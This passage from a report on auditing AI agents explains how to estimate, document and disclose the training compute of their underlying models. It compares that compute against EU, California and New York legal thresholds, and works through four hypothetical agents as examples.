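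| Pre-training | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 6 × parameters × tokens | Estimated |
| Post-training by Alibaba | No full figure | None | None | Undisclosed |
| Private synthetic data | No full figure | None | None | Undisclosed |
| Adapter 4 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × parameters × tokens | Estimated |
| Cumulative total, Commission rules of July 2025 | No single value | At least 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Sum of the known parts | Estimated |

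The low end of the pre-training range leaves out both embedding tables. The high end includes them and adds 8% for attention, assuming most training texts were about 4,096 tokens long. The range depends on Alibaba's token count being correct, and the shop should note that beside it. The shop can give only a minimum for the cumulative total, because the undisclosed parts could add to it but not reduce it.

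If a program needs one number, the shop can supply 1.7 × 10²⁴, labeled "pre-training only". Entering that figure as the cumulative total would count the undisclosed parts as zero.

### Evidence that could confirm the figure

Apart from the parameter count, an auditor would need the developer's help to confirm nearly every input:

| Input | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training tokens | Logs of the data processed in the final run, including repeats |
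| Chip-hours | Records from the software that assigned jobs to chips, or a cloud provider's invoices |
| Peak speed | The manufacturer's documentation for the chip and number format |
| Utilisation | Logged tokens per second during training |
| Reinforcement learning | Separate counts of the tokens written and the tokens used for updates |

Invoices and meter readings are useful because they come from outside the training team. Electricity use can support a claim about chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates power draw by multiplying the power of the chips by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, and by 1.08 to include cooling and other overheads in a 2025 data centre. An H800 draws up to 700 watts, so DeepSeek-V3's 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training would have used about 3.7 million kilowatt-hours. A meter reading of 4 million kilowatt-hours would fit the claim, while 40 million would suggest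 that the site did a lot of other work or that the developer left something out.

This evidence covers only the runs the auditor knows about. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, describes verifying both declared and undeclared runs as a challenge. A developer could hand over perfect logs for pre-training and leave out two months of reinforcement learning on another cluster. To find the missing run, an auditor would have to compare all the chip time available to the developer with the chip time used by the jobs it declared.

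Standard methods would make compute figures easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, argues in its *Issue Brief* that compute thresholds need clear standards for measurement and reporting. The Joint Research Centre also sees a need for such standards, particularly for complex architectures.

Some developers already have to document much of this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a provider that reaches the EU's systemic-risk threshold, or can reasonably foresee doing so, must notify the Commission within two weeks and include its compute estimate and method. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. It must protect trade secrets in the information it receives. The furniture shop can't rely on seeing the notification for a model it rents, but it can ask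 the provider for the estimate, its scope and the method.

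## What developers disclose and what stays unknown

The provider of the shop's complaints model has probably estimated its training compute, because legal duties in the EU depend on the figure, but the provider doesn't have to tell the shop. The entry for it in the shop's bill of materials will therefore be blank, and an auditor can't tell whether the provider refused to disclose the figure, the shop forgot to ask or nobody calculated it.

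Information about a model passes from its developer to the company that builds the agent and then to the auditor, and it can be lost at either step. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use the example of a customer service chatbot much like the shop's. One organisation provides the model, another hosts it and a third adds safety filters and specialist knowledge, and each can usually see only the parts it manages. Open weights make it easier to learn about the model itself, but the software around it can still be hidden.

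### Open models

Open models ought to be the easy case, since anyone can read their files. In their July 2026 study of Hugging Face, Erfan and colleagues started with 2,942,466 public models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and had OWASP's generator write a bill of materials for each. The generator also gives every file a completeness score out of 100. It calculates the share of fields present in each of five categories, multiplies each share by a weight and adds up the results:

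| Category | Maximum points | Mean share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the component | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

These add up to about 57 points. The generator then deducts 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing, and 10% or 20% if "critical" fields are missing. After these penalties the mean score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

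The perfect result for required fields is weak evidence of disclosure, because these fields describe the bill of materials and not the model. They are the format's name and version, a serial number and the document's version. The generator can fill them in even when a developer has published only the model's weights.

Architecture and parameter count aren't among the fields that Erfan and colleagues report on, so a file could omit both without lowering its score. The closest field, "hyperparameter", was present in 25% of files. The study does list architectures and sizes for the 269 models with the top score, many of them compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen, but the architecture column includes "Code LLM" and "Domain LLM", which describe uses rather than architectures. Training compute doesn't appear at all, and only 19 of the 97,940 files mentioned energy consumption.

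Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and information about training, were missing from every file. "Intended use" is a standard heading in model cards, so some developers had probably filled it in and the generator either doesn't look for it or can't recognise it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction logic may have affected the results. An auditor who finds such a field empty should read the model's page before concluding that the developer left it out.

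The score also measures whether a field is present, not whether its contents are true or useful. Almost every file had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions, or 0.22%, contained more than placeholder text. A false statement in the model-card documentation, such as that Qwen3-8B was trained on a dataset Alibaba never used, could raise the score.

In the study, 65% of files with a link to a research paper named a dataset, compared with 35% of files without one. Developers also tend to publish token counts in papers, so the shop should follow any link to a paper before it marks anything as missing.

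### Closed models

Closed models have no files to scan, so their documentation depends on what the developer chooses to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using one flagship model from each. The average score was about 41. Four indicators concern the model itself and nine concern compute.

The index has a single indicator for "basic model properties", which covers input and output types, size, components and architecture. A company has to disclose all of them to earn the point. The published totals imply that six companies did. The table sets this beside the two other disclosures that matter most for a compute entry:

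| Company and model | Basic properties, including size | Size of the training data | Compute of the final training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3), Writer (Palmyra X5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3), DeepSeek (R1), Meta (Llama 4) | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6) | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon (Premier), Anthropic (Claude 4), Google (Gemini 2.5), Midjourney (V7), Mistral (Medium 3), OpenAI (o3), xAI (Grok 3) | No | No | No |

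The companies in the second row don't disclose their training compute, but an auditor can estimate the pre-training portion from the active parameter count and the number of training tokens. DeepSeek earned four of the nine compute points, for details such as its hardware and training time, but none for the amount of compute. Its published figures were still good enough to test two estimation methods against each other. An auditor can therefore copy or calculate a figure for five of the 13 companies. For the companies in the last row, the auditor would have to rely on guesses about hardware or on benchmark scores.

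Most of the agents in the AI Agent Index run on models from the developers in that row. Wan and colleagues also compared their results with Epoch AI's estimates and found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute. Four companies, including Google and Amazon, earned their only compute point by naming the owner of the chips, which reveals little about a company that runs its own cloud.

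Many of the companies in the index publish a system card or technical report, but Wan and colleagues found that these documents generally leave out essential information about the model. Documentation for customers may describe only the model's input and output types. Companies sometimes publish documentation late or not at all. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 well behind schedule, and Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4.

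Scores apply to one model at one time, not to a company's later products. Mistral got zero for model information in 2025 based on Medium 3, but the parameter count of Medium 3.5 is public, and so are the total and active counts of Large 4, which came out this month. All the models in the index date from 2025 or earlier, so an auditor checking a newer one has to read that model's own documents.

Disclosure can also go backwards. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this partly reflects a harder test, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. AI21 Labs is a clearer case. In 2024 it disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP and energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, and in 2025 it disclosed neither for its newer model. The pair of numbers was worth more than either one alone, because an auditor could check them against each other.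 With chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 700 watts, and Epoch AI's allowances for servers and cooling:

$$\frac{6 \times 10^{23}}{4 \times 10^{14}} \times 700 \times 1.82 \times 1.08 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{12}\ \text{joules} \approx 570{,}000\ \text{kWh}$$

This is at the bottom of the range AI21 gave. This agreement doesn't prove that either figure was right, and AI21 may have used different chips, but a misplaced decimal point would have been obvious.

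### Who receives what under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires developers to give different information to different recipients. Annex XI lists what a developer must document for the regulator, including the compute, time and energy used in training. Annex XII lists what the developer must give to "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own systems. That list includes "the architecture and number of parameters" but not compute. The shop is a downstream provider of the model it rents, so it should receive the architecture and parameter count but has no automatic right to the compute figure.

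*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) turns these lists into a procedure. Independent experts drafted it, developers can choose whether to sign it, and those who do can use it to demonstrate compliance. Its *Model Documentation Form* has a column of tick boxes for each recipient. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the last column below adds what the developer has to publish:

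| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | About 20 words | Same | Same | Nothing required |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range | Nothing required |
| Training tokens | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing | A very wide range |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing | Nothing required |
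| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days | A range | Nothing | Nothing required |
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Same | Nothing | Nothing required |
| Models it was fine-tuned from | Names and versions | Same | Same | Nothing required |
| Hash or service address, as proof of identity | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Nothing required |

Developers must proactively send out the information in the downstream column. They have to provide the information in the two columns for authorities only after the AI Office makes a request that states a legal basis and a purpose. National authorities go through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk system that one company built on another's model. An agent that refunds furniture is unlikely to be such a system. For most agents, then, officials may never read the exact values in the developer's files.

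*Annex XII* lists "number of parameters", but the form gives a downstream provider only one of eight ranges, such as 5 to 15 billion or 100 to 500 billion. The shop could argue that a range isn't a number. The Code also lets the shop request any further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days. The shop could ask for the compute figure this way, but the developer could reply that building a refund agent doesn't require a FLOP count. The developer's duty is also subject to trade secret protection.

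Even the AI Office's copy of the form has no field for active parameters. An official who estimated a mixture-of-experts model's compute from its total parameter count and token count would get a figure many times too high. The official could use the chip-days instead, or ask for the active count separately. The "models it was fine-tuned from" row covers only modifications of models already on the market, so a developer that distilled a model from an unreleased teacher could leave the teacher out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by contrast, counts a teacher as a dependency.

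National authorities may have trouble interpreting training compute reported as an order of magnitude. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could round to the nearest power of ten and enter 10²⁵, which would make the model appear to be at the threshold, or drop the leading digit and enter 10²⁴. The form's instructions don't specify which method to use.

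Developers disclose very little to the public. The Code encourages them to consider publishing some of the documentation but doesn't require it. They must publish a summary of their training data that gives a range for its size. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so it is nearly useless for estimating compute. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission can include a model for reasons other than compute, so being on the list doesn't prove that a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

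Qwen3-8B's training compute is well above the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission uses as a guide for identifying general-purpose models, but the Code's documentation measures don't apply to models under qualifying open-source licences unless they pose systemic risk. The shop can count Qwen3-8B's parameters itself, but it has only an estimate of the training compute and can't oblige anyone to confirm it.

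### From the shop to the auditor

An auditor whom the shop hires doesn't appear in any column of the form. This person sees what the shop has recorded and is free to share:

| Field of the rented model | What the shop receives | Where the rest goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Both | At the shop, if it records only the alias |
| Architecture | A short description | At the provider, which keeps the details |
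| Total parameters | A range | At the provider; the range itself may stop at the shop if it came in confidence |
| Active parameters | Usually nothing | At the provider |
| Training compute | Nothing | At the provider |
| Lineage | Names of released parent models | At the provider, for teachers and unreleased models |

If the shop had bought a finished agent from a software company, that company would be the downstream provider, and it too could fail to pass on any of the values. The shop would have to secure a right to the model's documentation in the purchase contract, which is much easier before signing than after an incident.

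### Reasons for withholding, and some replies

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture, size, hardware and training compute. OpenAI cited competition and safety, which remain the main reasons developers withhold such details. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies now treat their heavy investment in compute as an advantage over competitors, though the companies did not tell them this.

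The competitive reason for withholding a parameter count is that rivals can use it to estimate the provider's costs. Suppose a rival learns that a model has 100 billion active parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s can then produce 7.2 million tokens an hour, and if it rents for two dollars an hour, a million tokens cost about 28 cents. Chips that serve customers usually run well below that speed, so the real cost would be higher, but the rival can still compare the estimate with the provider's price list to get a fair idea of its profit margin. Similarly, a rival that knows the training compute can estimate how much the developer spent on training.

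Safety is a good reason to withhold a detailed design or training recipe, which might help someone build a dangerous model, but a poor reason to withhold the parameter count or total training compute. Nobody can rebuild a model from knowing that its training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and anyone who stole the weights could estimate the parameter count from the size of the files.

IBM earned all 34 of the index's points for data, compute and other inputs. It also published a cost breakdown for its Granite 3 8B model, which shows that the final pre-training run accounted for only 2 million of the 10 million dollars spent. The example of IBM and Writer shows that a company can disclose these figures and stay in business, but not what OpenAI or Google would lose by doing the same. IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which may reward openness, and an 8-billion-parameter model reveals little about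 anyone's plans for frontier models.

One compromise is to disclose a range for the total parameter count, which would give an auditor part of the answer. This would reveal little to a rival, because the cost of running a mixture-of-experts model depends mostly on its active parameters. However, a range can also be too wide to help an auditor. The top range on the *Model Documentation Form*, "more than 1 trillion", has no upper limit, so it would include both a model with 1.2 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion.

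With confidential disclosure, developers report the precise figure, but only a limited group can see it. Officials who receive the form must protect trade secrets and keep the information secure. This works well for a regulator but poorly for everyone else, including the shop's auditor, who has to trust that someone at the AI Office asked for the number and checked it.

The third compromise is a yes-or-no statement of whether the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It's probably the best of the three for someone auditing agents. They can use it to determine whether a model needs closer review under a compute threshold, and it reveals almost nothing to competitors about a model they already assume is enormous. Developers make a version of this statement when they notify the European Commission of a model with systemic risk, so publishing it would take little extra work.

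The statement has to say which compute it counts, though. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁴ to generate private synthetic data. The answer is "no" for pre-training alone but "yes" under the Commission's rules for cumulative compute. A yes-or-no statement would also go out of date if the Commission moved the threshold, as experts have urged it to, while a compute figure would not.

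Emailing a provider to ask for missing details takes little effort and sometimes works. When the index first had companies fill in a standard report, in 2024, every company that had taken part the year before made new information public, and several revealed their training compute and hardware for the first time. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to search. The more open companies were presumably more willing to take part, so the shop shouldn't expect the same success with a reluctant provider.

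### Recording a missing value

The shop can't avoid gaps, and it should record why each one exists. In the *Model Documentation Form*, developers enter "N/A" if a model has no parent, if its inputs have no defined maximum size, or if customers need no special hardware because they use an API. They also enter "N/A" if they can't estimate training energy because their cloud provider hasn't given them the data, even though a number exists in principle and somebody might have it. The form has a separate place to explain what information is missing, but a program that reads only the main field would treat all these cases alike.

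Wan and colleagues handle the problem better. A company can earn a point for a figure it doesn't have if it admits this and names the party that does. The shop could use four codes, which extend the "undisclosed" status in its record:

| Code | Meaning | Example | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | The shop looked or asked, and the developer has not released the value | Training compute of the complaints model | Ask the developer |
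| Unknown to us | The shop has no value and hasn't established whether anyone does | Training energy of the abuse filter | Ask the shop to find out who might have it |
| Withheld by us | The shop has the value but can't pass it on | A size range received in confidence | Ask the shop for access under a confidentiality agreement |
| Not applicable | No such value can exist for this model | Number of experts in Qwen3-8B, which is dense | Nothing |

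The codes can change. If the shop asks the filter's supplier about energy and gets a refusal, "unknown to us" becomes "undisclosed". If the supplier replies that only its cloud company has the meter readings, the value is still unknown, but the shop can now record whom to ask. A size range that the shop is free to share belongs in the record as a lower and an upper limit with the status "declared", not as a missing value.

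In a CycloneDX file, the shop should leave out the property that would hold the number and explain its absence in the others:

```json
"properties": [
  {"name": "shop:compute:base:status", "value": "undisclosed"},
  {"name": "shop:compute:base:holder", "value": "model provider"},
  {"name": "shop:compute:base:asked", "value": "2026-10-05"},
  {"name": "shop:compute:base:reply", "value": "declined"}
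]
```

A bill of materials should never list undisclosed training compute as zero, because a program comparing the value with a threshold would pass the model without a warning. The same mistake can distort a whole survey. An auditor might collect records for 200 agents, of which 30 run on a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, 90 run on a model below it and 80 have no figure. Counting the blanks as zero gives a share of 15% above the threshold, while leaving them out gives 25%. The true share could be anything from 15% to 55%, and it is probably above 25% because the developers of the largest models publish the least.

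## Using the record to find agents built on frontier models

An auditor with records for many agents can sort them by comparing each model's training compute with a legal threshold. This is quick when a record has a reliable figure, but most records for closed models lack one, so the auditor also needs the model's name and lineage.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | What it marks | Status |
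|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines | More than 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | A general-purpose AI model | Guidance |
| EU, AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | A "frontier model" | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | A frontier model | From 1 January 2027 |

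The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the AI Act's text as amended to 27 July 2026. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it classifies a model with those capabilities as having systemic risk. This year's amendments did not change this threshold.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but it can't rely on the safeguards it has added. Its duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI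 models with systemic risk* lists the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data among the factors the Commission must consider. An auditor who finds a model below the threshold still has to check whether the Commission has designated it.

The 10²³ FLOP threshold is only a guide. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds the threshold and produces text, but it isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

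California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations", as quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A foundation model is trained on broad data and designed for general use. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the definition by training in integer arithmetic. The department must recommend whether to update the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

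*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) gives the same threshold of 10²⁶ for New York. Developers must register from November 2026 and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). New York has amended the act since passing it, so an auditor should check the current text for what counts as training compute and how it treats distilled models.

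Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that states may disagree about whether to count synthetic data or failed training runs toward training compute. A model could then be covered in one state and exempt in another, even if both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

The choice between the European and American thresholds matters more in practice. Sexton cites Epoch AI estimates that at least 30 models had passed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, but only a handful had passed the American threshold of 10²⁶. An auditor who reports that an agent runs on a "frontier model" should therefore say which threshold the model passed.

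### Whom the rules bind

All these rules apply to the companies that develop models. California's act covers any person that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to the National Law Review, and its strictest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds 500 million dollars. A company that only rents such a model for its agent didn't train it, so it falls outside that definition. Sexton gives Codex and OpenClaw as examples of agent systems that model-level rules don't cover.

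In the EU, the company that integrates a model into an agent may be the provider of an AI *system*, a role with separate obligations. The model's provider is normally whoever developed it and first supplied it in the EU. However, according to the European Commission, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the builder puts the model into an agent sold there anyway, the builder becomes the model's provider. The furniture shop should therefore check where a model's terms allow its use, as well as whether they allow commercial use.

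A builder can also become a provider by modifying a model heavily. The European Commission uses the one-third test as a guide:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot C_{\text{original}}$$

A third of Qwen3-8B's training compute is about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Full fine-tuning takes about as much compute per token as pre-training, so the shop would have to train the model on roughly 12 trillion tokens to reach that, whereas it trained its adapter on 20 million.

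If the builder doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. This can be much stricter than the limit based on the actual compute. Suppose a provider trained its flagship model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP but doesn't disclose the figure. A customer who knew it could use up to a third of that, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on a modification before counting as a provider itself, while a customer who didn't would reach the limit at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

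A builder that meets the test with a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. With an ordinary general-purpose model, its documentation has to cover only the modification. A builder that fine-tunes a model through a provider's API may not count as the modifier, because the Commission considers control over the weights an important factor and the provider usually keeps that control.

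A modification can push a model over the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP while using less than one third of the original training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, but the modification is only 22% of the original. On a plain reading, the second company doesn't become a provider, and the first never trained a model above the threshold. The Commission calls its test indicative, so it could decide such a case differently. An auditor should record "above" for the model and let a lawyer determine who owes the duties.

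### A screening procedure

The proposed steps below combine the legal thresholds with the records described so far. They don't come from a published audit standard.

1. **Resolve every model's identity.** List the exact version of each model the agent can use, including fallbacks, sub-agents' models and any models that users may select.
2. **Trace the lineage.** For each model, list the base models and teachers as far back as the evidence goes, and note where it stops.
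3. **Write the compute as a range.** Use a declared figure if there is one and an estimate if there isn't, and state which work it counts.
4. **Compare the range with each threshold.** Do this separately for every model.
5. **Check the names.** Look for the model, its base and its teacher on the Commission's list of systemic-risk models and in the developers' own statements.
6. **Record the result.** Enter "above", "below" or "cannot tell" for each threshold, with the reason and the date.

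In step 4, the result is "above" only if the low end of the range exceeds the threshold, and "below" only if the high end doesn't. The width of the range then decides how many models the auditor can sort. Using the Commission's 30% margin for providers and Epoch AI's three confidence labels, the limits for the 10²⁵ threshold are:

| Basis of the figure | "Below" if the figure is under | "Above" if the figure is over |
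|---|---|---|
| Provider's own estimate, within 30% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Confident, within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely, within a factor of 10 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Speculative, within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

A speculative estimate has to exceed 3.1 × 10²⁶ before the auditor can call a model "above" 10²⁵, so an auditor who relies on compute alone will have to record "cannot tell" for many closed flagship models. For California's threshold, every number is ten times larger.

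These limits are for judging evidence and don't replace the legal test. If a provider tells the Commission that its model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the auditor should record "above" even though the margin of error extends below 10²⁵, because the provider itself has reported a figure over the threshold.

The auditor should also check the unit. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the threshold in SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, as 10²⁶ floating-point operations *per second*, which is a speed, but the bill's threshold was a total number of operations. A program that compared a cluster's speed with 10²⁶ would place every model below the threshold.

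The list of names used in step 5 identifies models that are frontier in the ordinary sense, whatever their training compute. Sexton listed seven in May 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark, Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. At least one, Mistral Large 3, has since had a successor, so the auditor needs a list from the same month as the record.

A model can be on such a list without exceeding a legal threshold. Mistral Large 3, for example, has 41 billion active parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, it would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about 410 trillion to reach 10²⁶. The larger figure is eleven times the number of tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3-8B, so Large 3 is almost certainly not a frontier model under California's definition. The result should show whether a model was flagged because of its name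 or its training compute.

### Four invented agents

Suppose an auditor receives records for four agents from different companies:

| Agent | Model | Training compute in FLOP | EU, 10²⁵ | California, 10²⁶ | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking agent | Closed flagship | Undisclosed | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Yes, by name |
| Contracts agent | Fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below | No |
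| Tutoring agent | 8-billion-parameter student of a frontier model | 7 × 10²³ | Below | Below | Yes, by lineage |
| Invoice agent | Qwen3-8B, 90% of calls | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below | No |
| Invoice agent | Closed frontier model, 10% of calls | 4 × 10²⁵, declared | Above | Below | Yes, by compute |

**The booking agent** arranges business trips. Its record gives the flagship's exact version but lists the training compute as undisclosed. An outside research group has estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from rumours about the provider's hardware. That estimate could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, so the true value could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁷, a range that includes both thresholds. But the provider sells the model as its most capable, so the auditor can flag the agent from the model's name alone. If the record had listed only "large language model", the auditor would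 have had no basis for deciding whether to flag the agent.

**The contracts agent** reviews leases for a property company. The company calls the model by a name of its own, which appears in no public database, and the auditor can look up the compute only because the record gives DeepSeek-V3 as the base. The company fine-tuned it on two billion tokens:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{9}) \approx 4.4 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

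That is about 2,500 times less than a third of the original compute, so the company isn't the provider of a new model.

The base model's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is as high as a "confident" estimate can go and still count as "below" 10²⁵. To test the result, the auditor can consider what might account for the other 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to reach the threshold, such as generating private synthetic data. With a model of the same size, that much compute would generate about 90 trillion tokens, six times the pre-training set, so "below" is a safe answer. DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest open models at its release in December 2024, but DeepSeek has since released V4, so the name doesn't justify a flag today either.

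**The tutoring agent** helps schoolchildren with algebra. A small laboratory trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, many of them written by another company's frontier model:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is above the guide for a general-purpose model but a fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. Including the compute the teacher used to generate text wouldn't change the result. If the teacher had 100 billion active parameters and generated a trillion tokens, including those the laboratory discarded, that would add 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The teacher would have to generate about 46 trillion tokens to bring the student's total to 10²⁵ FLOP. The auditor can connect the agent to a frontier model only through the teacher's name in the lineage field.

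The legal answer would be less certain if the frontier developer had trained the student itself. The European Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and cites distillation as one reason for this broad view. A student with its own pre-training run of 15 trillion tokens looks like a new model, but if the developer shrank the flagship and briefly trained the result on the flagship's outputs, it might count as the same model, with the same duties. The record should therefore state who did the distillation and whether the student had its own pre-training.

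The invoice agent, which pays suppliers, uses Qwen3-8B for routine invoices, and a router sends the rest, about a tenth, to a frontier model. That model's provider has declared 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's rules. With a 30% margin, the range is 2.8 to 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The model would reach California's threshold only if the state counted enough extra compute, such as that used to train a teacher model, to roughly double the total.

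This is the only agent of the four that the auditor can flag from compute, and only because the record has a row for each model. Averaging the rows would hide the frontier model, because the average weighted by calls is about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold. No law applies to such an average. The agent should be flagged even if only one call in a thousand goes to the frontier model, with the share of calls shown beside the flag.

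### What to do with a flag

*Training Compute Thresholds* presents training compute as a way to pick out models that deserve further scrutiny. A flag on an agent should start a review and shouldn't block the agent by itself.

The auditor can begin with documents the developer already has to produce. In the EU, the developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. California and New York require transparency reports that include risk assessments, according to Sexton. The auditor may not have a right to see all of these documents, but knowing they exist makes it easier to ask for them by name.

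Those documents usually cover the model without the agent's tools. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents in their index. The auditor will therefore often have to test the agent directly. There is reason to do so even when the developer has tested the model well, because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market or in use.

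For the booking agent, the auditor should ask the provider whether training the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and treat it as "above" until the provider answers. This default is sensible for any agent whose actions are hard to undo. The auditor should then find out how much the agent can spend and whether a person approves each booking.

The tutoring agent's student model needs its own safety tests, since the teacher's evaluations don't apply to it. A student can pick up some of its teacher's abilities without learning to refuse the same requests. The auditor should also check whether the teacher's terms of use allowed the laboratory to train on its outputs.

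With the invoice agent, the tests have to reach the frontier model. A random sample of 20 invoices has a 12% chance of containing none that the router would pass on:

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

It is better to choose invoices that the log shows went to the frontier model, then check what that model can do that Qwen3-8B can't, such as approve larger sums.

The contracts agent's model does not trigger extra review. The agent still needs the ordinary checks on its tools and data, and a new screening if the company changes the base model or a legislature changes the threshold.

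### Existing practice and proposals

The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, is a working example of the first step, but it concentrates on features of the agents and leaves out features of the underlying models, such as training compute. An auditor could add training compute by looking up each model in Epoch AI's database, though many of the results would be "cannot tell".

A search by name, by contrast, would flag nearly all of the same 30 agents, because they rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so it would do little to sort them. Screening should be more useful where the models vary more, such as among the agents that a large company has bought or built for internal use. Some of those will run on small open models and others on flagship models, and the people responsible may not know which agents use which.

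Developers don't have to answer the Index's researchers, but a government could require answers through a registry. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register frontier models before deployment and confirm or update the entries twice a year. Governments would fine developers that didn't comply. Companies that use a frontier model, including agent builders, would have to verify that its developer had registered it, a duty that the EU, Californian and New York thresholds don't create.

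Such a registry would make the screening much simpler, because the shop could put a registration number in its bill of materials and an auditor could look it up instead of estimating compute. McKernon and colleagues compare the registry to the US database of medical devices, which gives each device a unique identifier so that regulators can track it throughout its life. They want the registry to keep sensitive information confidential, but the auditor would only need to confirm that the number was genuine and matched the exact version of the model.

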